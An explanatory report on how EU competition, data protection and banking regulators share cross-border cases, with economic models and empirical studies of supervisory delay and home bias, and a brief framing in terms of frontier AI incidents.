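# Coordinating regulators when a frontier AI incident crosses borders

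## How regulators share a case that crosses borders

Cross-border regulatory coordination means dividing one case among regulators in several countries. A firm can operate in many countries, but a regulator's powers stop at its own border. The regulator that hears from the victims therefore often has no right to search the firm's offices or question its engineers. The regulator in the firm's home country has those rights but may have received no complaints.

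Frontier AI widens this gap. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a developer can train one in one country and offer it almost everywhere. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaks into a company's network abroad, the victim is in the local regulator's jurisdiction, but a developer in another jurisdiction holds the logs that explain the break-in.

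Governments had to coordinate regulators across borders long before AI. The European Union has tried several approaches, most of them using regulatory networks, which are groups of national regulators that apply common rules and have a legal duty to cooperate, with or without a central body above them. Competition authorities have worked in such a network since 2004 and data protection authorities since 2018, while bank supervisors have gone through several versions. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the EU's approach to AI as a hybrid in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

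An invented case illustrates the differences. Norda is an online bank with its head office in country A. In country B it owns a subsidiary, a separate company with its own banking licence, and in country C it has a branch, which is legally part of the parent. All three countries belong to the EU. Engineers in A install new software that runs in all three. The software lets Norda and a rival bank see each other's planned fees, which breaks competition law. It also copies customers' account records to an advertising company, in breach of data protection law, and understates how many loans are going bad, which is a matter for bank supervisors. Customers in B notice first and complain there.

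### Parallel powers and case allocation

EU competition law bans agreements that restrict competition and the abuse of a dominant market position. Under the old system, firms notified their agreements to the Commission, which kept it from concentrating on the worst infringements. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) replaced that system with one in which the Commission and every national competition authority can apply the EU rules. The national authorities can order firms to end infringements, accept commitments from them and fine them. Together with the Commission, they form the European Competition Network.

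A, B and C may therefore each open a case against Norda and its rival. Case allocation, the process of deciding which authority handles the matter, follows the European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004). Suppose B's authority moves first. It must tell the Commission in writing before, or without delay after, its first formal investigative step, and the network's members receive a standard form naming the parties, the product, the territories and the suspected infringement. The members then normally have two months to agree on who keeps the case. An authority is "well placed" if it meets all three of the following conditions. The conduct must have substantial effects in its territory and take place or originate there. The authority must be able to end the whole infringement and punish it adequately. It must also be able to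 gather the evidence, with help from other authorities if necessary.

B has the complaints, but A has the software and the people who installed it, and one order from A would probably stop the exchange of fees everywhere. The Commission's notice gives the similar example of a joint venture that is based in one country and serves two. Both authorities are well placed to act, but the one in the country with the venture and the evidence can do so more efficiently. If Norda and its rival had instead agreed to stay out of each other's home markets, two authorities would act in parallel, each for its own territory. The Commission is particularly well placed once effects reach more than three member states, so a fourth country on Norda's list could change who takes the case.

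Each authority still has full discretion over whether to investigate. A's investigation is sufficient reason for B to suspend its own, but B has no duty to do so. Norda has no right to have a particular authority handle the case.

The binding rule in this system lets the Commission decide when national regulators disagree or fail to act. If the Commission opens its own proceedings, the national authorities lose the power to apply the EU rules to the same conduct. The Commission has partly limited its own use of this rule. Once the two months are over, it will in principle take a case only if national authorities are heading for conflicting decisions or one that plainly contradicts settled case law, if they are drawing the case out, if an EU decision is needed to develop policy or ensure effective enforcement, or if the authorities concerned do not object. A national authority must also send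 the Commission a summary of the case and the planned decision at least 30 days before ordering an end to an infringement, which gives the Commission a final chance to review it.

The network's members have unusually wide power to share information. They may send each other any matter of fact or law, including confidential material, and use it as evidence, even where national law forbids it. The receiving authority may use the material as evidence only to apply the EU competition rules, or national competition law in the same case, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. Tighter limits apply to using it to punish individuals, who usually have stronger rights of defence than companies.

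The other large exception concerns leniency, the reduction or cancellation of a fine for a firm that confesses to a cartel. If Norda's rival confesses in B, B's authority generally needs the rival's consent to pass the confession to A. It doesn't need consent if the rival has also confessed to A and can no longer withdraw, or if A promises in writing not to use the material to punish the rival, its staff or anyone else whom B's leniency protects. A also may not open an investigation based on the notice B sent to the network. These protections exist because firms would be less willing to confess to one regulator if doing so exposed them to all the others. The drawback is that the rival must file separately with each authority that might act, and decide where to file first.

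In an emergency, a national competition authority can order interim measures, which are temporary orders issued before the case is decided. These do not require the 30-day notice to the Commission. The Commission can also order interim measures if it finds a likely infringement and a risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition". It must first consult a committee of national authorities, which can meet seven days after receiving the draft instead of the usual fourteen.

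### A lead authority and a binding vote

Before 2018, data protection authorities had parallel powers and no strict rules for coordinating them. Gentile and Lynskey (2022) recount in *Deficient by Design?* that several authorities could claim the same case and apply their own standards to it, which encouraged forum shopping. Forum shopping is a firm's choice of where to base itself, or with whom to file, to get a more favourable regulator. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced this system with the one-stop-shop, under which a firm answers to the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. This lead authority is the firm's only point of contact on cross-border matters.

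A's regulator leads on Norda's leak of account records. The regulators in B and C are concerned authorities, meaning that the case affects their residents. B's regulator takes complaints and passes them on. It could handle the matter itself only if the leak concerned just Norda's establishment in B or substantially affected just people in B, and even then A's regulator would have three weeks to claim the case.

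The later steps come from Articles 60 and 65 of the European Union's data protection regulation. A investigates, shares relevant information and sends a draft decision to B and C, who have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If neither does, the draft binds all three. If B objects, A can revise the draft, which gives B and C two more weeks to object, or it can reject the objection and send the dispute to the European Data Protection Board. The Board is made up of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The Commission attends without a vote.

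The Board has one month, which it can extend to two, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it cannot reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and its chair breaks any tie. The Board (EDPB, 2021) describes its task as resolving a dispute between authorities, so its decision binds A, B and C. A must issue the final decision to Norda within a month of hearing from the Board.

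Those deadlines add up to roughly four and a half months from the first draft to the final decision, if A rejects B's objection outright and refers the dispute at once. But they start only when the draft exists, and the 2016 regulation sets no date for the draft beyond "without delay", so a slow lead regulator can hold a case for years without missing a deadline. B's position is weak during that time. It can send information and opinions, but the vote comes only after A has written a draft from a file that A assembled.

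Gentile and Lynskey argue that this gives the lead an outsized role and that the system's failings come partly from its design, whereas many critics blame a few lenient national authorities. They also acknowledge that it is hard to compare authorities' performance without reliable comparative data. One advantage of the design is that a single lead prevents several authorities from reaching contradictory decisions on the same conduct. B also has ways to get around a passive lead.

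B can request mutual assistance from A, which must answer within a month. If A does not, B may take a provisional measure on its own territory, and the law presumes that the matter is urgent. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 also lets a concerned authority such as B order an urgent measure immediately, without waiting for A. The measure is valid in B's own country for up to three months. B could forbid Norda to copy the records of customers in B, then ask the Board for a final binding decision, which the Board must make within two weeks by simple majority. Until the Board acts, customers in C have no protection unless C's authority issues its own order.

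The European Union's new *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) will require the lead to send the other authorities an early summary of key issues, so that they can argue about the direction of a case before a draft decision settles it. Investigations will have a deadline of 15 months, or 12 months for simpler cases, and the lead can extend the 15-month deadline by 12 months in particularly complex cases, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The rules apply from 2 April 2027, according to MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025). A late decision will still be valid, so the deadline matters mainly because of what the other authorities can do when the lead misses it. If B has told A that people need protection and A then misses an extended deadline, the law will presume the urgency that B needs to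 adopt its own measure.

### Home and host supervisors

Under banking law, a supervisor's role depends first on which country licensed the bank. The home supervisor is in the country where the bank is based, and host supervisors are in the other countries where it operates. Norda's branch in C is part of the parent, so A's supervisor does most of the supervision there. B's supervisor licensed the subsidiary and supervises it directly, while A's supervisor also oversees the group as a whole. A's supervisor chairs a college of supervisors, a standing group in which home and host authorities exchange information and plan their work on one bank.

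When the understated loans come to light, A and B have to agree on how much extra capital the group and the subsidiary must hold. They have four months by law to reach a joint decision. If they fail, A decides for the group and B for the subsidiary, and the two decisions may conflict. Either can prevent this by referring the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA) before the four months run out.

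After the financial crisis, national leaders called for a body that would make national supervision better and more consistent and strengthen oversight of cross-border groups, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010). The regulation gave the European Banking Authority (EBA) mostly indirect powers over national supervisors. For example, where the EBA sees signs of a material breach of the money-laundering rules, it can ask a national authority to investigate and consider sanctions. The national authority must report within ten working days on what it has done or plans to do.

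The EBA offers non-binding and binding mediation for disputes between authorities. Under its *Rules of procedure for the settlement of disagreements between competent authorities* (2020), a panel handles binding mediation and must seek an impartial settlement. The EBA's *Mediation* page lists only two binding decisions. The first, from 2018, settled a disagreement between the EU's resolution board for failing banks and Romania's central bank. The second, from 2023, involved the Spanish and Belgian deposit guarantee funds. Neither appears to be a dispute between a home and a host supervisor over everyday supervision. The list could be short because the threat of a binding decision pushes supervisors to settle, or because they would rather live with a disagreement than take a fellow supervisor to mediation. The list alone is not enough to tell which.

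The EBA's binding decisions also must not impinge on a member state's budgetary responsibilities, and a government that thinks one does can contest it. This matters most in a crisis, when B may want to keep the subsidiary's cash in B to protect local depositors and A may want to use it to save the parent. The home supervisor must alert the EBA and the other authorities as soon as it can, but B can act on its own to protect the subsidiary. The EBA can instruct national supervisors to take particular steps only after the Council, where the governments meet, has declared an emergency.

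### One central decision-maker

If A, B and C all use the euro and Norda is large, most of that bargaining disappears. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, with teams of its own staff and national supervisors. A Supervisory Board that includes the national supervisors drafts each decision, which takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days, or within 48 hours in an emergency. National supervisors oversee smaller banks, though the ECB can take over supervision of any of them.

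If the ECB, or in some cases the Single Resolution Board, finds that Norda is failing or likely to fail, the case moves to the Board, another central body, which draws up a scheme to rescue or break up the bank. The scheme enters into force within 24 hours unless the Commission or the Council objects, and national authorities carry it out. If the Board sees no public interest in a European scheme, Norda goes into insolvency under national law, and the case is again split along national borders.

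The ECB can make Norda correct its loan figures, but it has no power over the fee exchange or the leaked records, which the competition network and the data protection authorities handle. One piece of faulty software at one bank thus leads to three procedures, each with a different leader, and what one set of regulators finds does not automatically reach the others.

The Commission now wants a central role in consumer protection as well. On 11 November 2026, it proposed to investigate large cross-border cases itself and to fine firms up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). At present it can only coordinate national authorities. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to discuss the plan.

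The table below sets the four arrangements side by side. Courts can review decisions under each of them, so it leaves the courts out.

| | Parallel powers (competition) | Lead authority and vote (data protection) | Home and host supervisors (banking) | Central decision-maker (large euro-area banks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens a case | Any national authority, or the Commission | The lead authority; others handle purely local cases | Home supervisor for the group and its branches, host supervisor for a subsidiary | The ECB; the Single Resolution Board once a bank is failing |
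| Who decides | Each authority that keeps the case | The lead, after the others have had four weeks to object | Home and host jointly; without agreement, each for its own part | The ECB, on its Supervisory Board's draft; the Single Resolution Board for a failing bank |
| Who can overrule | The Commission, by opening its own proceedings | The European Data Protection Board, by vote | The EBA, if a supervisor refers the dispute in time | The Governing Council, for a supervisory draft; the Commission or the Council, for a resolution scheme |
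| What authorities may share | Any fact or legal point, as evidence; leniency material usually needs consent | All relevant information; answers to a request serve only the purpose of that request | Essential information unasked and relevant information on request, under professional secrecy | The ECB and national supervisors must exchange information; the ECB can also demand it from the bank |
| What happens in an emergency | A national authority or the Commission orders interim measures | A concerned authority orders measures in its own country for up to three months; the Board can decide in two weeks | Home supervisor alerts the others; hosts protect their own subsidiaries | Supervisory drafts pass within 48 hours, resolution schemes within 24, unless someone objects |

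### Speed, information sharing and forum shopping

A network of regulators can be quick at one stage of a case and very slow at another, so its speed should be measured in three ways, all starting when the harm begins. Time to first knowledge ends when any regulator learns of the harm. Time to first binding measure ends when a regulator issues an order the firm must obey, even a temporary one. Time to final decision ends when the authority in charge closes the case, leaving aside appeals. Suppose Norda's software goes live and begins causing harm on 1 March, B's data protection authority receives a complaint on 1 April and issues an urgent measure on 1 May, and A adopts the final decision two years after the software went live. The three times are one month, two months and two years.

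Each figure needs a note on where it applies. B's order in May does not protect people in C, and B may know about the leak for weeks before A, the only authority that can inspect Norda's servers, learns of it. Where nobody can date the start of the harm, the first report to a regulator has to be the starting point, which makes a network look faster than it was.

Information sharing is harder to count. It is better assessed by what one authority sends another, how early, and whether the recipient may act on it. Norda's internal logs are much more useful to B than a notice that a case exists, and logs that B may read but not use as evidence fall in between. The number of messages between authorities measures activity, which can be high even when they share little of substance.

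Each arrangement allows a different kind of forum shopping. Under the one-stop-shop, Norda could move its main establishment to a country with a mild data protection authority. A bank can open a branch to stay under its home supervisor or a subsidiary to come under the host's, and a cartel member can choose where to confess. Central supervision prevents most of this, although a bank near the size threshold might still prefer to stay below it. Intent is difficult to prove because companies also choose headquarters for tax, language and staff, so the presence of many large firms under one regulator is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence would be a firm that moved or restructured after one regulator became stricter than another, with no better explanation for the timing.

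## Economic models of divided supervision and the studies that test them

Phrases such as "without delay" leave a regulator free to act late, or to tell its counterparts abroad very little, without breaking any rule. For more than twenty years, economists have modelled what regulators do with that freedom, nearly always with banks as the example. Most of the models assume that a national supervisor weighs gains and losses inside its own country and ignores those abroad. The supervisor in these models is honest and competent, and it serves the national parliament and taxpayers it answers to.

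### When the home country gains from waiting

The simplest version of the argument compares two amounts. Let L be the loss that the home supervisor expects if it waits, s the share of that loss that would fall in its own country, and C what intervening now would cost its own country. The supervisor intervenes if

s × L > C

In *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union*, Dell'Ariccia (2015) notes that the losses can include the supervisor's reputation and a national champion as well as money.

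Suppose waiting to intervene in a bank risks a loss of 100, and intervening costs the home country 30. If 60 of the loss would fall abroad, a home supervisor that counts only domestic losses compares 40 with 30 and intervenes. If 80 would fall abroad, it compares 20 with 30 and waits, although the countries together then risk 100 to save 30. The supervisor waits whenever more than 70 of the loss would fall abroad, even if the bank is no healthier.

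In practice the bias shows up as delay, because banks usually weaken gradually. Suppose that intervening in time costs the home country 30 and prevents a failure that would cost 500 across all countries. A supervisor that counted every country's losses would step in once the chance of failure passed 6 percent, where the expected loss is 30. A home supervisor with 60 percent of the losses abroad waits until the chance reaches 15 percent, and one with 80 percent abroad waits until 30 percent. Everyone affected would call that last intervention late, but its timing was best for the supervisor's own country.

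Sharing the cost removes the bias. If foreign governments paid 80 percent of the cost, matching their countries' share of the loss, the home country would pay 6 to avoid a loss of 20, and its supervisor would intervene. A side payment would also work. Intervention saves the foreign countries 80 and leaves the home country 10 worse off, so any payment between 10 and 80 benefits both sides. However, agreeing on a payment during a crisis is difficult. *Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2014) reviews earlier theoretical work showing that governments that bargain over a rescue after the bank has failed tend to provide too little money, and that agreeing on shares beforehand does better.

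Small host countries are in the weakest position. Ahmad Fontán, Beck and colleagues (2019) point out that in many of the countries a World Bank advisory centre works with, subsidiaries of foreign banks are vital to the local economy but too small to matter to their parent banks. For the home supervisor, s × L is then small even when the host faces a national emergency.

### Messages that the other side cannot check

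The same calculation gives the home supervisor a reason to withhold information from the host. If it tells the host how weak the bank is, the host may freeze the subsidiary's cash, which could force the intervention the home supervisor wanted to delay.

*Cooperation in international banking supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models the exchange between supervisors as cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the recipient cannot verify. Each supervisor cares only about its own country. In the model, the two supervisors reach the best decision on closing a bank only if their interests match perfectly, and the decision improves as their interests move closer together.

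An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why the messages become vague. The home supervisor knows the chance that a bank will fail, while the host knows only that every figure from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The home supervisor wants the host to step in above 30 percent, but the host would prefer to step in above 20. The host can't trust an exact report, because if the chance were 25 percent, the home supervisor would do better to say 15. It can trust a report of "above 30" or "below 30", because the home supervisor has no reason to lie about that. When the host hears "below 30", it estimates the chance at 15 percent, the average for that range, and does not step in. The report gives the host some information, but the host still fails to act on banks between 20 and 30 percent, where it would have stepped in had it known the exact figure.

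If the host instead prefers to step in above 10 percent, "below 30" still means 15 percent on average, so the host steps in whatever the home supervisor reports and restricts healthy banks along with weak ones. *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (Rønde and Holthausen, 2005), which uses a later version of the model, finds that supervisors close banks that should stay open and leave open banks that should close. It also finds that a supranational supervisor with no information of its own can do better, especially when national interests are far apart. This is an argument for a central fallback even where the central body knows less than the national authorities.

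The model fits opinions better than documents. The recipient cannot check a statement like "the bank is sound", but it can check a loan file or a server log. A duty to hand over raw records therefore leaves the holder less room to slant the information than a duty to report an assessment, though the holder still chooses which records to look for.

Holthausen and Rønde show that a bank can also exploit the division by spreading its investments across countries to escape closure. In the worked example, a bank with 60 of its potential losses abroad could move another 15 there. The home supervisor would then compare 25 with 30 and leave the bank alone.

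### Competition between regulators

Regulators that never share a case can still affect each other through the standards they set. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models national regulators who care about both the stability of their own banking system and the profits of their own banks. Stricter rules make a country's banks safer, which benefits foreign banks that deal with them, but also make its banks less competitive abroad. A regulator acting alone ignores the benefit to foreigners and worries about the lost business, so both effects push it towards laxer rules.

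Suppose that tightening the rules in one country brings stability worth 4 to that country and 4 to its neighbour, but costs its own banks 6. A country that tightens alone loses 2, so without an agreement neither does. If both tightened, each would gain 8 and pay 6, so both would be better off. The cost would probably fall too, because neither country's banks would lose customers to the other's.

A common regulator solves this by setting one standard for every country, but that standard may suit some of them badly. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez therefore expect a union of regulators to form among countries whose financial markets are closely linked and whose regulatory needs are similar.

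Dell'Ariccia also concludes that joining a union that leaves some countries out is less attractive to a country with strong links to outsiders, because the stricter common rules put its banks at a disadvantage against the outsiders' banks. Once the union exists, outsiders have less reason to join, since its members' stricter standards already make them safer without their having to adopt those standards. By this reasoning, a strict regional regime does not necessarily attract other countries. Prestige, or the size of the market that members can open or close, might still attract them, but the model includes neither.

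### Foreign depositors, borrowers and shareholders

The simple formula loads the whole cost of intervening onto the home country. Beck and colleagues drop that assumption and ask who gains and loses when a supervisor lets a weak bank carry on. Their bank raises 1 unit of money, of which a part d is deposits and other debt and the rest is shareholders' equity. It invests the money in a project that succeeds with probability p and then returns R. If the project fails, it returns nothing and the wider economy suffers a cost c. The supervisor learns p midway. It can close the bank and recover the 1 unit, or let it continue. For a purely domestic bank, closing is right when

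p < (1 + c) / (R + c)

Now let D, E and A be the home country's shares of the bank's debt, its equity and the firms it lends to. A supervisor who counts only home gains and losses closes the bank when

p < (D·d + E·(1 − d) + A·c) / (D·d + E·(R − d) + A·c)

If D, E and A are equal, they cancel out and the second rule becomes the first. A bank that is 80 percent foreign in every respect therefore gets the same treatment as a domestic one, because its home supervisor counts only a fifth of both the costs and the benefits. Letting a bank carry on is a gamble that mostly benefits shareholders, while depositors and borrowers bear much of the damage if it goes wrong. The home supervisor is therefore too lenient when depositors and borrowers are more foreign than shareholders, and too strict when shareholders are more foreign.

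Beck and colleagues calculate this using R = 1.085, d = 0.9 and c = 0.5. The first four rows of the table show their cases, and the last two apply the same formula to banks that are more international.

| Bank | Chance of failure at which the home supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Fully domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of deposits foreign | 7.5% |
| Half of lending foreign | 6.4% |
| Half of equity foreign | 2.8% |
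| 80% of deposits and lending foreign, all equity domestic | 18.3% |
| 80% of deposits, lending and equity foreign | 5.4% |

The model also bears on the choice between branches and subsidiaries. A host supervisor tends to be too strict with a subsidiary, because the depositors and borrowers are local but the owner is foreign. The home supervisor tends to be too lenient with large foreign branches, because the customers are abroad and the owners are at home. Since leniency benefits shareholders, banks may open more branches than is good for everyone else. Small branches cause little trouble, as they hardly affect the home supervisor's decision about the parent.

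These results hold under several changes to the model, including replacing closure with bailouts and letting the supervisor favour one group over another. But they depend on shareholders being the ones who gain when a weak bank stays open. If closing a bank early mainly hurt its borrowers, for example, the direction of the bias could reverse.

### Local inspectors under a central decision-maker

Moving the decision to a central body solves the problem of ignored foreign losses, but national staff may still carry out the inspections. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2021), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, study a system in which the central body has authority over the banks but relies on local supervisors for the information it needs to act.

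Dell'Ariccia gives a simple example in which banks choose a low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk project, with expected returns of 1.8, 1.55 and 1.275 per unit invested. Society prefers the low-risk project. Banks with little capital prefer the high-risk project because their depositors or the state bear most of the losses, and banks with a middling amount of capital prefer the medium-risk project. A supervisor who discovers a risky project can force the bank to switch to the low-risk project.

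Suppose that intervening costs the local supervisor 0.4 and the central one nothing. Switching a high-risk bank gains society 0.525, so both supervisors want to do it. Switching a medium-risk bank gains only 0.25, so the local supervisor would leave that bank alone, while the central one would intervene. Because the local supervisor must pass on whatever it finds, it can protect the medium-risk banks only by not finding anything.

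The local supervisor cannot tell the banks apart before it inspects them. Each high-risk bank it uncovers raises its payoff by 0.125, and each medium-risk bank reduces that payoff by 0.15. If medium-risk banks make up more than about 45 percent of those it would uncover, it does better by inspecting less thoroughly. High-risk banks then go undetected as well, and banks may take more risk than they did under the lenient local supervisor alone. If high-risk banks are common enough, the local supervisor keeps inspecting and the tougher central supervisor makes everyone safer. Which outcome occurs depends on how far apart the two supervisors' preferences are and on the mix of banks.

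No one in this example hides a document or disobeys an order. The centre can punish a local authority for withholding a report, but it is much harder to prove that an inspector should have searched more thoroughly. Dell'Ariccia expects the conflict to be worst for banks that matter greatly to one country but little to the union, for banks with large cross-border business, and in countries whose governments can least afford a rescue. He notes that the euro area has some protection against it, because the European Central Bank can take over the supervision of any bank and its own employees lead on-site inspection teams of mixed nationalities.

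In a model described on Oxford Law Blogs (2016), a host supervisor that monitors a bank's subsidiary well also protects the home country's deposit insurance fund, because the subsidiary's assets can cover losses at the parent. The home supervisor relies on this and monitors too little. A single supervisor for both would correct the problem, but the bank may respond by turning its subsidiaries into branches, or its branches into subsidiaries. If it does, supervisors monitor less than before.

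### Evidence from the crisis of 2007 to 2009

Beck and colleagues tested their model on 55 banks in Western Europe and the United States in which governments intervened between 2007 and 2009. They measured how weak each bank was just before the intervention by the price of its credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. The annual price, or spread, rises when investors think a default is more likely, so a high spread suggests that the supervisor had waited a long time to act.

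They took each bank's spread three days before the intervention and compared banks with different foreign shares, controlling for size, state ownership and whether the intervention came after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Spreads were about 0.8 to 1 percent lower for each extra percentage point of foreign shareholders and about 0.8 to 1.3 percent higher for each extra point of foreign deposits or assets, both in the direction the model predicts. A bank with 25 points more of its deposits and assets abroad would have had a spread about 20 to 40 percent higher shortly before its supervisor intervened.

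Beck and colleagues answer most of the obvious objections. If investors had seen interventions coming and priced them in, spreads would have moved differently for more international banks in the last four weeks, but they found no clear sign of this. Adding 40 banks that escaped intervention, to correct for the selection of failing banks, left the results much the same. They also predicted the breaking point for 25 banks that had no intervention, and actual spreads were below it on 98 percent of days before the Lehman collapse and about 87 percent afterwards.

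The evidence is still fragile. The sample is small, at 55 banks, and the correlation between foreign shares and spreads is statistically significant only after controls are added. Spreads also reflect how much help investors expect from the state. If investors expected governments to be less generous to banks with many foreign creditors, those banks would have had higher spreads at the same level of health, and their supervisors would appear to have acted late when they had not. The results fit the theory, but the study cannot distinguish supervisors' delay from investors' doubts about a rescue.

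Whether a country had one banking supervisor or several made no consistent difference to how late supervisors intervened. The finding concerns agencies within the same country, so it doesn't settle whether coordination across borders is slow.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

A much cleaner test comes from the United States, where banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. The law makes the two take turns examining many of these banks at set intervals, so a bank cannot arrange to have the milder examiner in a bad year. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules.

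Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly offset this by upgrading more often when their turn came. Banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits when the federal supervisor was in charge, so the difference went beyond the rating. In states where the gap between the two supervisors was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government's crisis aid. That last comparison is weaker evidence, because states differ in many ways besides their supervisors.

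The researchers traced the gap partly to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy, and to some extent to differences in resources. They found no support for the popular explanation that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. This is the same home bias as in the models, but here the rules and the bank are the same and no national border is involved.

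American banks can also change their supervisor by changing their charter, which makes the United States a good place to study forum shopping, but the findings conflict. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, took a fairly favourable view of switching, since banks that switched tended to earn higher returns afterwards without a clear rise in risk. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that supervisors rated newly arrived banks better than similar ones, and that banks which had switched failed more often. A bank may switch because its business has changed or because it wants to escape its current supervisor. The banks chose when to switch, so neither study is protected against selection bias in the way the rotation design is.

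### Banks that moved under the European Central Bank

Size largely determined which banks moved to European Central Bank supervision in 2014, and researchers have compared them with banks that stayed under national supervisors.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, compared pairs of banks that lent to the same firm, one supervised by the European Central Bank and the other by its national supervisor. Because both banks had the same borrower, riskier customers could not explain the differences between them. Banks under central supervision had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks under national supervision. National supervisors had treated larger banks more gently, and the central supervisor ended this.

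They also found drawbacks to central supervision. The banks' internal risk models became less informative. This is close to what Carletti and colleagues' model predicts, though the cause might be the centre's standardised approach rather than half-hearted local inspectors. Riskier lending also moved to smaller banks that had stayed under national supervision. Firms that depended on the more tightly supervised banks invested less and had lower sales and employment.

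Some of the effect came before the new supervisor started. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, found that banks due to move to it cut their lending relative to banks that were staying, in order to raise their capital ratios. The European Central Bank was examining the incoming banks' balance sheets at the time, so the study cannot separate the effect of a tougher permanent supervisor from that of a one-off inspection.

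*The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper that surveys the subject, describes the same trade-off in general terms. A central supervisor sees more of the system and leaves banks less room to play one authority off against another, but it is further from the banks and may lack a local supervisor's specialised knowledge. The European studies suggest that both sides of this trade-off are real, but they do not show which is larger, because researchers can measure a firm's lost investment within a few years but not a crisis that never happened.

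### Agreements to cooperate

Most countries that cooperate on bank supervision have no common supervisor. They sign agreements, which range from a promise to share information to joint crisis exercises, as Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner explain in a VoxEU column. For *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, they collected by hand the agreements among 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 onwards and examined whether banks with foreign subsidiaries were more stable when their home supervisor had agreements with the subsidiaries' host countries.

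Cooperation was linked to greater stability only among smaller banks with a large share of foreign subsidiaries. It made no visible difference for the largest banking groups. Countries that expect more benefit from cooperation are more likely to sign agreements, so the link between agreements and stability could partly reflect the kind of countries that sign.

One explanation for the result on large banks is that their groups extend beyond any set of agreements. If the home supervisor starts working closely with one host, the group can move risk to a country outside the arrangement. Support for this comes from a sharper comparison of two subsidiaries in the same host country whose parents share a home country. Both face the same local conditions and national policy, and their parents differ only in where else they operate. When the home country signs agreements with one parent's other host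 countries, that parent's subsidiary lends much more than its rival. More lending is not necessarily riskier, but the groups clearly respond to the gaps between agreements.

The agreements also offer little guidance for when the home supervisor's incentives are worst. Before the financial crisis, memoranda and colleges of supervisors did not cover managing a bank's failure, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), and countries had to deal with failing banks on their own. Agreeing to exchange information in good times does not change what the home country pays when it intervenes.

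### Regulators outside banking

There is theory about firms' location choices under the GDPR and EU competition law, and there are many individual cases. But no published study appears to test those choices the way studies of banking have, by using the rotation of American examiners or comparing two banks that lend to the same firm.

A data protection test would have to compare firms that moved after one authority became stricter with similar firms that had no such reason to move, but few large firms move at all. A test of where cartel members confess first would need confession dates from many authorities, which rarely disclose them.

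Bank researchers also have a measure of how late regulators act, which researchers in other fields lack. A bank's market price changes every day, an intervention has a date, and a hidden loss usually comes to light. A leak of personal data may never be discovered, and no market quotes a daily price for how dangerous an AI model is. Researchers with a good measure of delay would still need to tell a biased regulator from an understaffed one. Agarwal and colleagues could do this only in part, even with far better data.

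The logic of the home supervisor's choice applies in other fields as long as the harm falls abroad and the burden of acting falls at home. A data protection authority leading a case that involves a large employer is in this position, but its reluctance may be weaker than a bank supervisor's because it never has to pay for a rescue. The size of the effects doesn't carry over. Federal bank examiners downgrade twice as often as state examiners, but that ratio can't be used to estimate how much slower a lead data protection authority will be than the authorities that send it complaints.

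For frontier AI, the home regulator's incentive to act would depend on the balance of foreign and domestic interests. A developer with most of its users abroad and its owners, staff and taxes at home resembles the fifth bank in the table, and its home regulator would have reason to wait. If the developer also has many users at home, a faulty model harms them too, and the regulator's incentive to act is much stronger. The bias toward waiting should therefore be largest for harms that happen only abroad, such as an agent that breaks into a foreign company's network or a chatbot that fails in a language few people at home speak.

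## Case statistics and official audits

The data protection network is a good place to look for signs that home regulators wait longer when the harm falls abroad. Ireland leads the cases against Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok but has little more than 1 percent of the EU's population, so nearly everyone in the EU whom those firms could harm lives in another country.

### The caseload

According to *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report, national authorities entered 414 new cross-border cases in their shared database in 2025, started 1,299 procedures under the one-stop-shop and issued 572 final decisions. The ratio of final decisions to procedures, 44 percent, is not a reliable measure of how many cases authorities finish within a year, because a procedure appears to be one step in a case, such as circulating a draft, and a single case can involve several. Many of the 572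 decisions must also have closed cases from earlier years.

Authorities ran 1,173 procedures to decide which of them would lead a case and which were concerned. They also made 376 formal requests for assistance and 4,200 voluntary ones. Only a formal request starts the one-month deadline after which the requesting authority can act by itself, so about eleven in twelve requests put no legal pressure on the recipient.

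The EDPB's *Register of final one-stop-shop decisions* held 1,603 decisions in November 2026. The true total is higher, because national law keeps out some or all decisions by the authorities of the Netherlands, Lithuania and three German states. The latest eleven were all small cases about a person's right to see or erase their own data. Five ended without a sanction, three were dismissed, two led to a reprimand and one had an outcome labelled "other".

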